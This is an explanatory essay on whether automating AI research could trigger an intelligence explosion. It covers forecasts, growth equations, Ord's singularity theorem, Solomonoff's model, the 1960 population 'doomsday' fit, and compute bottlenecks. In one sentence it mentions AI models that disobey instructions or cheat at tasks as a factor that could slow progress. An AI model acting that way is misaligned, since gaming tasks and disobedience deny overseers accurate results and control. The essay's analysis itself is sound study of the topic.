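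The group had already changed its method in August. It used to rely on METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers and extend that trend. The speedup is closer to what they want to predict, but the method still assumes that the trend continues.

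Larger groups give later dates, partly because they forecast different events. In July 2026, the forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was October 2032 for the first general AI system. To qualify, a system has to pass robotics tests and a two-hour conversation with judges who try to expose it as a machine. In June, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a median of 2050 from its expert panel and 2047 from superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. It asked about AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100, which the panel gave an 80% chance. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

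The wording of a question can affect forecasts more than the choice of experts does. In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, asking them to assume that science continues without disruption. They gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave the same chance that machines could fully automate every occupation by 2116, although the two events sound almost the same.

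Field (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading AI companies. Company researchers see the newest systems first, but they also have more reason to believe in what they are building. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies and governments to keep more of their advanced coding and research systems to themselves. If they do, academics and public forecasters will increasingly base their judgments on older models.

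### The paper of September 2026

On 28 September 2026, 22 researchers and policy experts set out the case for taking an intelligence explosion seriously in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026). The paper defines an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. Good defined it by how far machines would surpass people, so an explosion in the new sense could end well short of one in his.

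Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, but a company can run many copies of an AI system at once. Proponents of this argument estimate that once AI reaches expert level in this work, a single company could use its current computing power to do the work of at least millions of top researchers. These AI systems could then help build better ones. Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026) reports that, in some models, progress becomes ten times faster than today within a year and a half after AI research is fully automated.

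The year and a half begins only when AI can do all of AI research. The authors cite tentative extrapolations that AI will be able to carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028, which is still short of full automation. According to Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio*, they describe their evidence as preliminary, mixed and sometimes indirect, and they do not call an explosion inevitable. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) reports that they think the explosion has not begun, though the newest systems are probably close to the turning point.

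The paper also discusses what could slow the process, including shortages of data and computing power, shrinking returns to research, and models that disobey instructions or cheat at tasks. Training a large model takes three months or more. For a year's progress to take five weeks, either training would have to become much faster or most of the gains would have to come from improvements that don't require a new large model. The paper is therefore much better support for the claim that AI progress could speed up greatly if AI research is automated than for any particular date.

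### A deliberate slowdown

Chan and colleagues want governments to be able to slow an intelligence explosion. They suggest a speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities, a way to shut down high-stakes experiments, and international agreements that would let countries slow down without fear of falling behind. If these measures worked, they would be what Chalmers called active prevention. OpenAI has paused training of its most capable models, Stan reports, so a leading company can stop, at least for a time. But Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected global control of AI and did not want to stifle its growth, according to Key4biz's *Più governance pubblica contro i rischi dell'AI, la ricerca*. The competition that Vinge described is still the main obstacle to a lasting agreement.

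A slowdown would affect some forecasts much more than others. Lifland and colleagues explicitly assume no substantial slowdown, so their date would no longer apply if there were a two-year pause in 2027. Chalmers allowed centuries, so the same pause would barely affect his argument. To prevent a singularity for good, every country able to build the machines would have to keep holding back, including countries that gain the ability later as computing gets cheaper.

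## How self-improvement could run away

Whether self-improvement runs away depends on how much each gain in capability speeds up the next. If a better AI system only slightly shortens the work of building its successor, progress may speed up for a while and then slow down. If each gain makes the next one come much sooner, capability could in principle pass every level before a fixed date. Many recent models of an intelligence explosion start from a single equation that covers both outcomes.

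### One equation, three outcomes

Let *A* be the capability of an AI system on some numerical scale, and let d*A*/d*t* be the rate at which it grows. The equation is

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*<sup>*r*</sup>

The constant *k* sets the overall pace. The exponent *r*, the returns parameter, sets how strongly current capability speeds up further improvement. If *r* is 0, capability has no effect on the pace, so *A* grows by the same amount every year. If *r* is 1, doubling capability doubles the rate of growth, so *A* grows by a fixed percentage each year, which is exponential growth. Doubling capability less than doubles the rate when *r* is between 0 and 1, and more than doubles the rate when *r* is above 1.

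When *r* is not 1, the quickest way to solve the equation is to look at *A*<sup>1−*r*</sup> instead of *A*. By the chain rule, this quantity changes at a rate of (1 − *r*)*A*<sup>−*r*</sup> times d*A*/d*t*. Putting in *kA*<sup>*r*</sup> for d*A*/d*t* cancels the powers of *A* and leaves (1 − *r*)*k*, which is constant. So *A*<sup>1−*r*</sup> follows a straight line from its starting value:

*A*<sup>1−*r*</sup> = *A*<sub>0</sub><sup>1−*r*</sup> + (1 − *r*)*kt*

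If *r* is below 1, the line slopes upwards, and *A* grows forever without becoming infinite on any date. If *r* is above 1, the exponent 1 − *r* is negative, so the left-hand side is 1 divided by a power of *A*, and the line slopes downwards. *A* becomes infinite when the line reaches zero, at time 1/((*r* − 1)*kA*<sub>0</sub><sup>*r*−1</sup>). Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, because *A* passes every finite level before that date.

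For example, let *A* start at 1 and let *k* be 0.693 a year, which makes *A* double every year when *r* is 1.

| Years | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 4 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 9.1 | 16 | 57 |
| 6 | 21 | 64 | about 7,400 |
| 7 | 30 | 128 | over 40 million |
| 7.2 | 32 | about 148 | infinite |

The last row is for 7.215 years, when *kt* is exactly 5. With *r* at 0.8, *A*<sup>0.2</sup> has risen from 1 to 2, so *A* is 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32. With *r* at 1.2, *A*<sup>−0.2</sup> has fallen from 1 to 0, so the curve has its vertical asymptote here, a line it approaches but never crosses.

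A small change in *r* can determine whether doublings slow down or speed up. With *r* at 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before. With *r* at 1.2, the first doubling takes a little over 11 months and each later one takes about 13% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 7.2 years.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026), who works on AI governance at Oxford, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach the asymptote, where capability would become infinite. They expect the equation to stop matching reality before then, but it could still describe a short period in which capability changes enormously. In the example, if the curve held until year 7 and then failed, it would still have correctly described growth of more than 40 million-fold.

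### Where the exponent comes from

The equation gives no reason for *r* to have one value and not another. Recent work derives it from the economics of research, starting with an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of technology:

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>1−*β*</sup>

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers, and *δ* is each researcher's productivity. The exponent *λ* is at most 1. When it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, because two teams may make the same discovery and large groups spend more time coordinating. If *λ* is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to progress twice as fast.

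The exponent *β*, which is greater than 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so a team of the same size achieves a smaller percentage improvement each year as technology advances. If *β* is 0.5, a fourfold improvement in technology halves the team's yearly percentage improvement. With a fixed number of researchers, growth in this model therefore can't even stay exponential. Jones argued that past growth was exponential because better technology let the population grow, which supplied more researchers.

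AI could supply them much more directly. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, each as well as a human researcher, and let *A* now stand for how efficiently they use computing power. A company with an amount of compute *C* then has *CA* units of research labour, because doubling the efficiency lets it run twice as many copies on the same chips. Replacing *L* with *CA* in Jones's equation gives

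d*A*/d*t* = *δC*<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>1−*β*</sup> = *δC*<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>1+*λ*−*β*</sup>

If compute grows slowly enough to treat *C* as constant, this is the original equation with *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. The loop runs away if *λ* is greater than *β*, meaning the benefit of more researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of the research. A *λ* of 0.7 and a *β* of 0.5 would give the runaway in the table, and swapping the two numbers would give the slowest of its three curves. The actual values of *λ* and *β* have to be estimated from data.

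In this model, the amount of AI labour explodes. Each AI researcher is as good as before, but the company can run more of them. Ord therefore calls it a labour explosion, and regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. He points out that nobody using this approach has yet modelled an intelligence explosion. The model is so far compatible with the claim that AI will stop at human limits, and it can't confirm Good's prediction that machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

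### Faster than every exponential, with no singularity

In the original equation, any *r* above 1 leads both to growth that eventually overtakes every exponential and to a singularity, so it is easy to assume that the two always go together. Ord shows that they don't. He replaces *kA*<sup>*r*</sup> with a general function *f*(*A*) and works out how long the climb to infinity takes. At capability *A*, a small gain d*A* takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*). Adding up these times over the whole climb gives

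*t*\* = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), from *A*<sub>0</sub> to infinity

If *t*\* is finite, there is a singularity at that time. If it is infinite, capability can keep growing faster and faster without reaching one. In both cases, *f*(*A*) has to stay positive, or capability would stop growing at some finite level.

Ord's example is *f*(*A*) = *A* log *A*. The percentage growth rate is then log *A*, which rises without limit, so *A* eventually outgrows any exponential. But *A* never becomes infinite in a finite time, because its doubling times are roughly proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the sum of these fractions grows without limit. The growth is doubly exponential, meaning that the number of digits in *A* grows exponentially. If *A* starts at 10 and reaches 100 after a year, it squares every year, reaching 10,000 after two years, 100 million after three, and a number with more than a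 thousand digits after ten.

In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Kendiukhov (2020) found the same split in a model where AI takes over from its human engineers. While people do the engineering, AI improves exponentially, because human intelligence stays the same. Once AI matches them and takes over, its growth rate depends on its own intelligence. If the growth rate is proportional to that intelligence, *r* is 2 and there is a singularity. If it is proportional only to the logarithm of that intelligence, growth is doubly exponential and there is no singularity. As an illustration, Kendiukhov measured AI by processor speed, doubling every 18 months, and assumed humans start 100 times ahead. AI then takes over after about ten years, and the version with proportional returns reaches infinity about two years later. The two versions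 are identical until the handover, so a smooth exponential trend today fits either.

The *A* log *A* case would arise if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grew with the logarithm of that number, perhaps because they picked up a few useful ideas from each other. Kurzweil preferred this form to one with a singularity, partly because he couldn't see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. Ord admits the range of functions between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow, and that a little duplicated effort could push growth out of that range. He says such growth would be little more than an interesting footnote if improvement were really continuous.

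### The time it takes to go round the loop

AI improves in rounds. A person or an AI system has to finish a piece of work before the next system can benefit from it. Ord calls the length of a round the "generation time", by analogy with populations and nuclear chain reactions. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, designing a better method of pretraining takes months, and replacing the most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades.

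A loop whose generation time never changes can't produce a singularity, however much each round achieves. Only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability on that date is finite. Suppose each round takes a year and raises capability from *A* to *A* + *A*<sup>2</sup>. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and reaches about 3.3 million after five years. If the same rule worked continuously, with d*A*/d*t* equal to *A*<sup>2</sup>, capability would become infinite after one year. In yearly rounds, it grows doubly exponentially but never becomes infinite. The same is true if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

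If the rounds can keep getting shorter without limit, a singularity becomes possible again. Ord's theorem gives two conditions, and a singularity occurs if and only if both hold:

- The Zeno condition is that the generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds finish before a fixed date.
- The boundlessness condition is that the gains from all the rounds add up to more than any finite amount.

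When both the Zeno condition and the boundlessness condition hold, the loop completes all of its infinitely many rounds by a fixed date, and capability passes every finite level before then. If the Zeno condition fails, the loop completes only finitely many rounds by any given date. Capability stays below some finite level, even after infinitely many rounds, if the boundlessness condition fails.

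Doing extremely well on one condition can't make up for failing the other, as two of Ord's examples show. In the first, the rounds of a loop take a day, half a day, a third of a day, a quarter of a day and so on, and each round multiplies *A* by 2<sup>*A*</sup>. Starting from 1, *A* goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after the fourth round, a little over two days in, it has 620 digits. This loop has no singularity, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on has no finite total. In the second, the *n*th round takes 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup> days, which is only slightly less, and adds just 1/*n* to *A*. After two days, *A* has gone from 1 to about 3. But this loop does have a singularity, because its rounds take about 101 days in total and the gains have no finite total.

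The loop with no singularity would be by far the more alarming of the two in practice. Whether a loop has a mathematical singularity depends on what happens over infinitely many rounds, but people would have to live through the early ones, so the theorem can't be used to predict how disruptive a particular loop would be. It does help in judging a claim that capability will become infinite on a certain date, because it shows that the length of the rounds matters more than the gain in each. A shrinking doubling time isn't enough to support such a claim, because doubling also speeds up when each round takes just as long as the last but multiplies capability by more.

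Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero, which would make faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity the normal case. This is an engineering judgement, not part of the theorem, but it is hard to dispute. Each generation of AI might find ways to speed up the training of the next, but every training run would still take a lot of computation, and chips take time to make. Very short loops exist, but they improve only a small part of the system. For example, an agent that keeps rewriting the software around a fixed model would probably soon run out of useful changes.

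### Solomonoff's doublings

Solomonoff (1985) gave a simple example of a shrinking generation time in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, which tried to estimate how fast AI would advance once machines did computer science. In Ord's version, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. Because they run on those computers, they then work twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling. The one after that takes six months, then three months, and so on. The total time, 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... years, is 4 years, so computing speed becomes infinite at the end of year 4. The tenth doubling finishes about a day and a half before that.

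If no doubling can take less than three months, the first four doublings still finish at 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75 years, but the fifth takes three months instead of six weeks and finishes at year 4. Computers are then 32 times as fast as at the start, whereas without the floor their speed would be infinite. The floor prevents the singularity, but growth continues exponentially at four doublings a year, reaching 512 times the starting speed by year 5 and more than 8,000 times by year 6.

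In his own, more careful model, Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years when human computer scientists did the work, and that the rate of halving was proportional to the size of the research community, including both people and machines. A fixed sum would be spent each year on more artificial researchers at the current price. In the resulting equation, the community's growth rises with the square of its size, so the model behaves much like the one with *r* at 2. If a year's spending could buy machines equal to the whole human community at the starting price, the singularity came in under five years. In this model, spending less delayed the singularity but could not prevent it. It took about 11 years with a tenth of that money and a little over 21 with a hundredth.

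Solomonoff acknowledged that his model assumes the cost of computing will keep falling. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations stop being valid near them, and he predicted only that the community would grow at least 100-fold in the 11 years. He left out the growing difficulty of research, which Jones later included in his own equation as *β*. Chip makers have needed more and more researchers and money to keep improving chips at the same pace, so a community twice the size may not halve the doubling time.

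But in an afterthought, Solomonoff suggested that one machine with *n* times the processing capacity would achieve much more than *n* times as much science, because its parts could share everything they knew, while human colleagues have to talk to each other. It would be like having "two experts in the same head". In Jones's equation that would mean a *λ* above 1, which economists normally rule out because they have human teams in mind. This was only a conjecture, since nobody had such a machine to test in 1985.

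### A runaway that ends in a plateau

Ord expects a real explosion to meet two limits, one on how short the rounds can get and one on capability itself. In the course he finds plausible, growth is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds shorten towards the time machines need and the growth rate climbs, so growth is faster than exponential. When AI does all the research and the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, room for improvement runs out and capability levels off.

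This course depends on each round improving capability by a fixed percentage. If ideas got so much harder to find that each round added only a fixed amount, growth after the speed-up would be linear. If the percentage gain rose from round to round, growth would keep accelerating even if rounds stayed the same length, as it does in the example where each yearly round adds *A*<sup>2</sup>. Ord notes that other rules for the gain can still produce distinct phases if the rounds stop getting shorter before capability reaches its ceiling.

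The last two stages of Ord's course form a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that biologists use for a population in a limited space. Its equation is

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*(1 − *A*/*K*)

where *K* is the ceiling. When *A* is far below *K*, the bracket is close to 1, and growth is almost exponential. As *A* approaches *K*, the bracket approaches 0 and growth stops. Take the earlier example, with *A* starting at 1 and doubling every year, and add a ceiling of 1,000. After five years *A* is 31, when without a ceiling it would be 32. After ten years it is 506 instead of 1,024, and after fifteen it is 970 instead of nearly 33,000. For the first five years, even someone with very good measurements might not notice the ceiling.

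So growth could plateau after rising by almost any amount, because the mathematics doesn't set the height of *K*. If *K* were close to the human level, the human-limits claim would be right. If it were a million times higher, something very like Good's intelligence explosion would happen before growth levelled off. Ord criticizes discussions that tacitly assume an explosion would continue to the limits of intelligence itself, since it could run out of improvements much earlier. He also warns against taking comfort from the lack of a singularity. Even without one, AI that made research ten times faster and changed nothing else would give the world a decade's progress every year.

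### A singularity that failed to arrive

Researchers have already fitted a finite-time singularity to real data, and its date has passed. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois extrapolated the growth of world population in the journal *Science*, and found that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Fruit flies in a bottle compete for food and space, so crowding slows their growth. The three researchers argued that people are different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population could improve its living conditions and grow faster. Using 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, they arrived at the formula

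*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)<sup>0.99</sup>

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. As Willms explains in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the growth equation behind it is a power law with an exponent of about 2, so it has the same form as the runaway equation for AI. Each doubling takes about half the time left before the singularity, exactly as in the version of Solomonoff's example that becomes infinite after four years.

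The typical error of the fit was about 7%, which is impressive for rough estimates spanning two thousand years. The researchers calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. Some commentators read the paper as a tongue-in-cheek response to fears about population, according to *Another Doomsday?* (IBTimes UK, 2026). The paper also argued for lowering birth rates, so the researchers evidently thought that population growth could still depart from the formula.

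The formula predicted world population well for about thirty years. According to *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (UA.News, 2026), the historian Alan MacEachern found that it was more accurate than most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s, and that the real population fell behind it only from about 1993. But Willms writes that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. After that the gap widened quickly, and by November 2022 the formula gave about 45 billion people, while the real number was about 8 billion.

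But the acceleration had ended long before the totals showed it. In *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, Ortiz-Ospina (2026) puts the peak of the growth rate in 1963, at just over 2% a year. The formula required only about 1.5% that year. Because the population was growing faster than required when its growth began to slow, the total took decades to fall behind the formula. Anyone who compared only the totals with the formula in the 1980s would have thought the theory still fit the data. By 2020 the formula required growth of more than 14% a year, and the real rate was below 1%.

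The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen said of von Foerster, "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right." The demographer Dean Spears explains why in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (Popular Science, 2026). The population had boomed because fewer children were dying, but death rates can fall only so far, and once most children survive, families tend to have fewer of them. Technology kept improving but no longer sped up population growth, which broke the feedback loop. The runaway model of AI similarly depends on greater efficiency turning into more research labour. If companies used the saved computing power to serve customers instead, the loop would weaken even if research remained just as productive.

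Even if the theory was right, the date was less certain than it looked. The original paper's margin of five and a half years covered only the scatter in the data and assumed that the formula was correct. *End of the world in 2026?* reports that a date of around 2100, with a different exponent, also fits the data reasonably well. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko re-examined the pattern with data up to 2023. He found that growth of this kind began only around 1700 and extrapolated it to a singularity in 2030.

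In *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024), the United Nations expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly. The rise to that peak will look rather like a logistic curve. *End of the world in 2026?* suggests that the 1960 model failed because it had no term for finite resources. The logistic curve fits better than that explanation does, since farmers kept the world mostly fed, as von Foerster and his colleagues had expected, and growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children.

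## Whether AI research yields enough to sustain the loop

If AI systems take over AI research, self-improvement will keep accelerating only if the labour they add outweighs the growing difficulty of the work. The equations alone can't show whether that will happen, so people on both sides draw on the record of research in other fields and the few figures that AI companies publish.

### Thorstad's reasons for doubt

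In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that the hypothesis is an extraordinary claim about growth and therefore needs extraordinary evidence. Even steady exponential growth can be too slow to fit the hypothesis. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. In Nick Bostrom's 2014 model, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad says defenders of the hypothesis must show why growth would stay so fast over many rounds of improvement and haven't, though he doesn't call such growth impossible.

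A commenter under a summary of the paper by Harris asked what evidence would satisfy Thorstad, short of the intelligence explosion itself. The commenter also thought people are probably close to the least intelligent beings that could design something smarter than themselves. If so, intelligence far above ours is possible, but that doesn't establish how quickly anyone could reach it.

Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and the remaining ones are deeper and warier. US regulators approved more than 40 drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. AI systems doing research might keep track of existing knowledge better than people do, and Thorstad grants that this would help. But he attributes the difficulty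 to the problems themselves, so it should affect both human and AI researchers.

His example closest to AI is computer chips. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept doubling transistor counts on schedule only by putting far more labour and capital into research.

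This finding is weaker evidence against the singularity hypothesis than it seems. An eighteen-fold increase in research effort is a little over four doublings. Over the same 43 years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of effort yielded about five doublings of capacity. If machines had done all the research, and their number had grown in proportion to chip capacity, each doubling of capacity would have supplied far more researchers than the next doubling needed. But people did the research, and faster chips did not increase their number, so the growth described by Moore's law did not become explosive.

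The example does support Thorstad's warning against projecting past growth forward. Most experts expected Moore's law to end this decade or thought it already had. The best transistors are only about ten times the diameter of an atom, dense circuits overheat, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. Thorstad infers that any route to better AI will eventually meet similar physical and financial limits. That is surely right, but AI companies have so far made up for the slowdown by buying more chips, and the limits could lie far above human level.

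He also argues that a single bottleneck can slow the whole loop. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of the steps in an algorithm without limit but cannot speed up the remaining tenth, the algorithm can run at most ten times faster. Another commenter on Harris's summary replied that the inputs to AI can partly replace one another. A developer who runs short of data can look for algorithms that need less of it, or use computing power to generate more. How far such substitution can go is an empirical question, and how far other inputs can replace computing power has become one of the main disputes about an intelligence explosion.

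Thorstad's remaining reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than hardware. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would now be 33 million times as intelligent as in 1972, which he finds implausible. Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

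But whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. Every extra 400 points in a chess rating multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so if the rating rises steadily, the odds rise exponentially. Comparing chess ratings with transistor counts gives a good reason not to treat more transistors as more intelligence. It can't show whether better AI speeds up research enough to sustain the loop, because neither measures that.

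Thorstad uses Bloom's finding again in his reply to Bostrom, who held that the growth of machine intelligence equals design effort divided by the difficulty of improvement. According to Harris, Bostrom thought that a roughly constant design effort had doubled computing capacity every 18 months. Any extra effort from machines would then have sped up the doublings. But design effort had been growing all along, so some of the effort Bostrom expected machines to add would be needed just to maintain the pace.

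### Measuring the return to research

The calculation for chips, doublings of output per doubling of input, is a standard way to measure returns. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* counts how many times output doubles when the total research effort to date doubles, and also calls the result *r*. This number differs from the exponent in the growth equation, which Ord writes as 1 + *λ* − *β*. In Jones's model, progress stays steady when *λ* times the growth rate of research effort equals *β* times the growth rate of technology, so the ratio of technology growth to effort growth is *λ*/*β*. With a *λ* of 0.7 and a *β* of 0.5, the ratio is 1.4 and the exponent is 1.2. Both are above 1 when *λ* exceeds *β*, so either can be used as a test. The ratio is easier to estimate, and economists call it the return to research.

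For AI software, the question is whether doubling research effort at least doubles the quality of the algorithms when the number of chips is fixed. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes existing estimates of the number of doublings in quality per doubling of effort as possibly below 1, with a good chance of being above it. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) concludes that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automates AI research. That paper and a 2024 survey of ways to estimate such returns, by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, both find that software progress does not accelerate by itself when research labour stays constant. These findings are compatible because automation would let research labour grow with every improvement.

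*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate the return from two growth rates. The first is the growth of algorithmic efficiency, or how quickly the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls. The second is the growth of research effort, an average over staff and computing power weighted by company spending on each. The return is the logarithm of efficiency's yearly growth factor divided by the logarithm of effort's.

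They assume that research effort triples every year. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Estimates of efficiency growth vary much more, and so does the return that follows from them:

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Growth per year | Return if effort triples |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, training small models | 1.5× | 0.4 |
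| Gundlach and colleagues, training the largest models | 2.5× | 0.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, pretraining | 3× | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, all stages of development | 3.5× | 1.1 |
| Ho, all stages of development | 10× | 2.1 |

Published estimates are therefore consistent with a return anywhere from well below 1 to about 2, before allowing for error in the growth of effort. Ho and colleagues' 3× would give a return of 1.6 if effort had doubled each year, or 0.7 if it had grown fivefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so effort may now be growing much faster than it used to. The method also assumes steady growth, so it would become unreliable in the kind of acceleration it is supposed to predict.

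Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that most algorithmic progress has helped large models more than small ones, so better algorithms may be of little use without more computing power to run them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithmic efficiency. If compute stays at 100, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising efficiency further has no effect. They add that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because companies kept increasing the scale, and might have looked for different methods if the supply of chips had been fixed.

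### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and a test can take a lot of computing power, so a million researchers with a million ideas might have only enough chips to test a few thousand of them. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and the final training of its models used 10%. In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) give this dependence on physical resources as one reason experts disagree so strongly.

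Economists describe how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. In the simplest version of their formula, labour and compute have equal weight:

*R* = (½*L*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + ½*E*<sup>*ρ*</sup>)<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>

Here *R* is the effective research input, *L* is AI labour and *E* is the compute available for experiments. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − *ρ*), so it is 0.5 when *ρ* is −1. If both inputs start at 1 and compute stays there, the formula for that case becomes *R* = 2/(1/*L* + 1). As labour grows without limit, 1/*L* approaches 0 and *R* approaches 2, so unlimited AI labour only doubles the research input. When *ρ* is 0, the elasticity is 1 and the formula becomes *R* = √(*L* × *E*). A hundred times as much labour then gives ten times the research input.

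| Growth in AI labour | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.71 | Elasticity 0.87 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 100-fold | 2.0 | 3.9 | 6.8 | 10 |
| Million-fold | 2.0 | 5.6 | 46 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5.7 | about 100 | unlimited |

According to *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, economic estimates of *ρ* run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap the speed-up at between about 2 and about 100 times. A speed-up of 2 times would be modest, while 100 times would fit a century of progress at today's pace into a year. The research group Epoch AI used −0.4, which gives a cap of about 6. These caps also assume equal weights. At an elasticity of 0.5, giving compute a weight of one-tenth instead of a half raises the cap from 2 to 10.

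The bottleneck also raises the return to research needed for a runaway. At an elasticity of 1 with equal weights, research input grows only as the square root of labour, so the return has to exceed 2 instead of 1. Of the estimates in the earlier table, only Ho's tenfold growth would be enough, and only barely. At any elasticity below 1, extra labour matters less as it accumulates, so acceleration on a fixed stock of chips must eventually stop.

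Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity for AI research in 2025, using changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both of them, call the results inconclusive. A central uncertainty is whether experiments need more compute as models grow. If researchers can test ideas on small models, a company whose compute has grown a hundredfold can run far more experiments. If they have to test ideas at nearly full size, most of the added compute goes into making each experiment bigger, and compute will be much harder to replace with labour.

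A company could measure how labour and compute affect progress by giving its teams random amounts of each and comparing the results. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest a cheap alternative, in which managers estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to work out whether AI progress is already self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating even if the number of people and chips stopped growing. Their condition is that three quantities multiply to more than 1:

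- the return to research
- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%
- the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%

They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Tripling training compute raises the score by about 7 points, and they assume that tripling algorithmic efficiency does the same. With a return of 1, research effort must also triple to keep progress from slowing. So a 7-point gain has to triple research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so by this test the newer model would have to raise Anthropic's research effort by about 15%.

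The figure is uncertain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. More recently, Anthropic staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. To average 15%, the gain would have to be roughly tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining. They think even 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Research also depends on more than labour.

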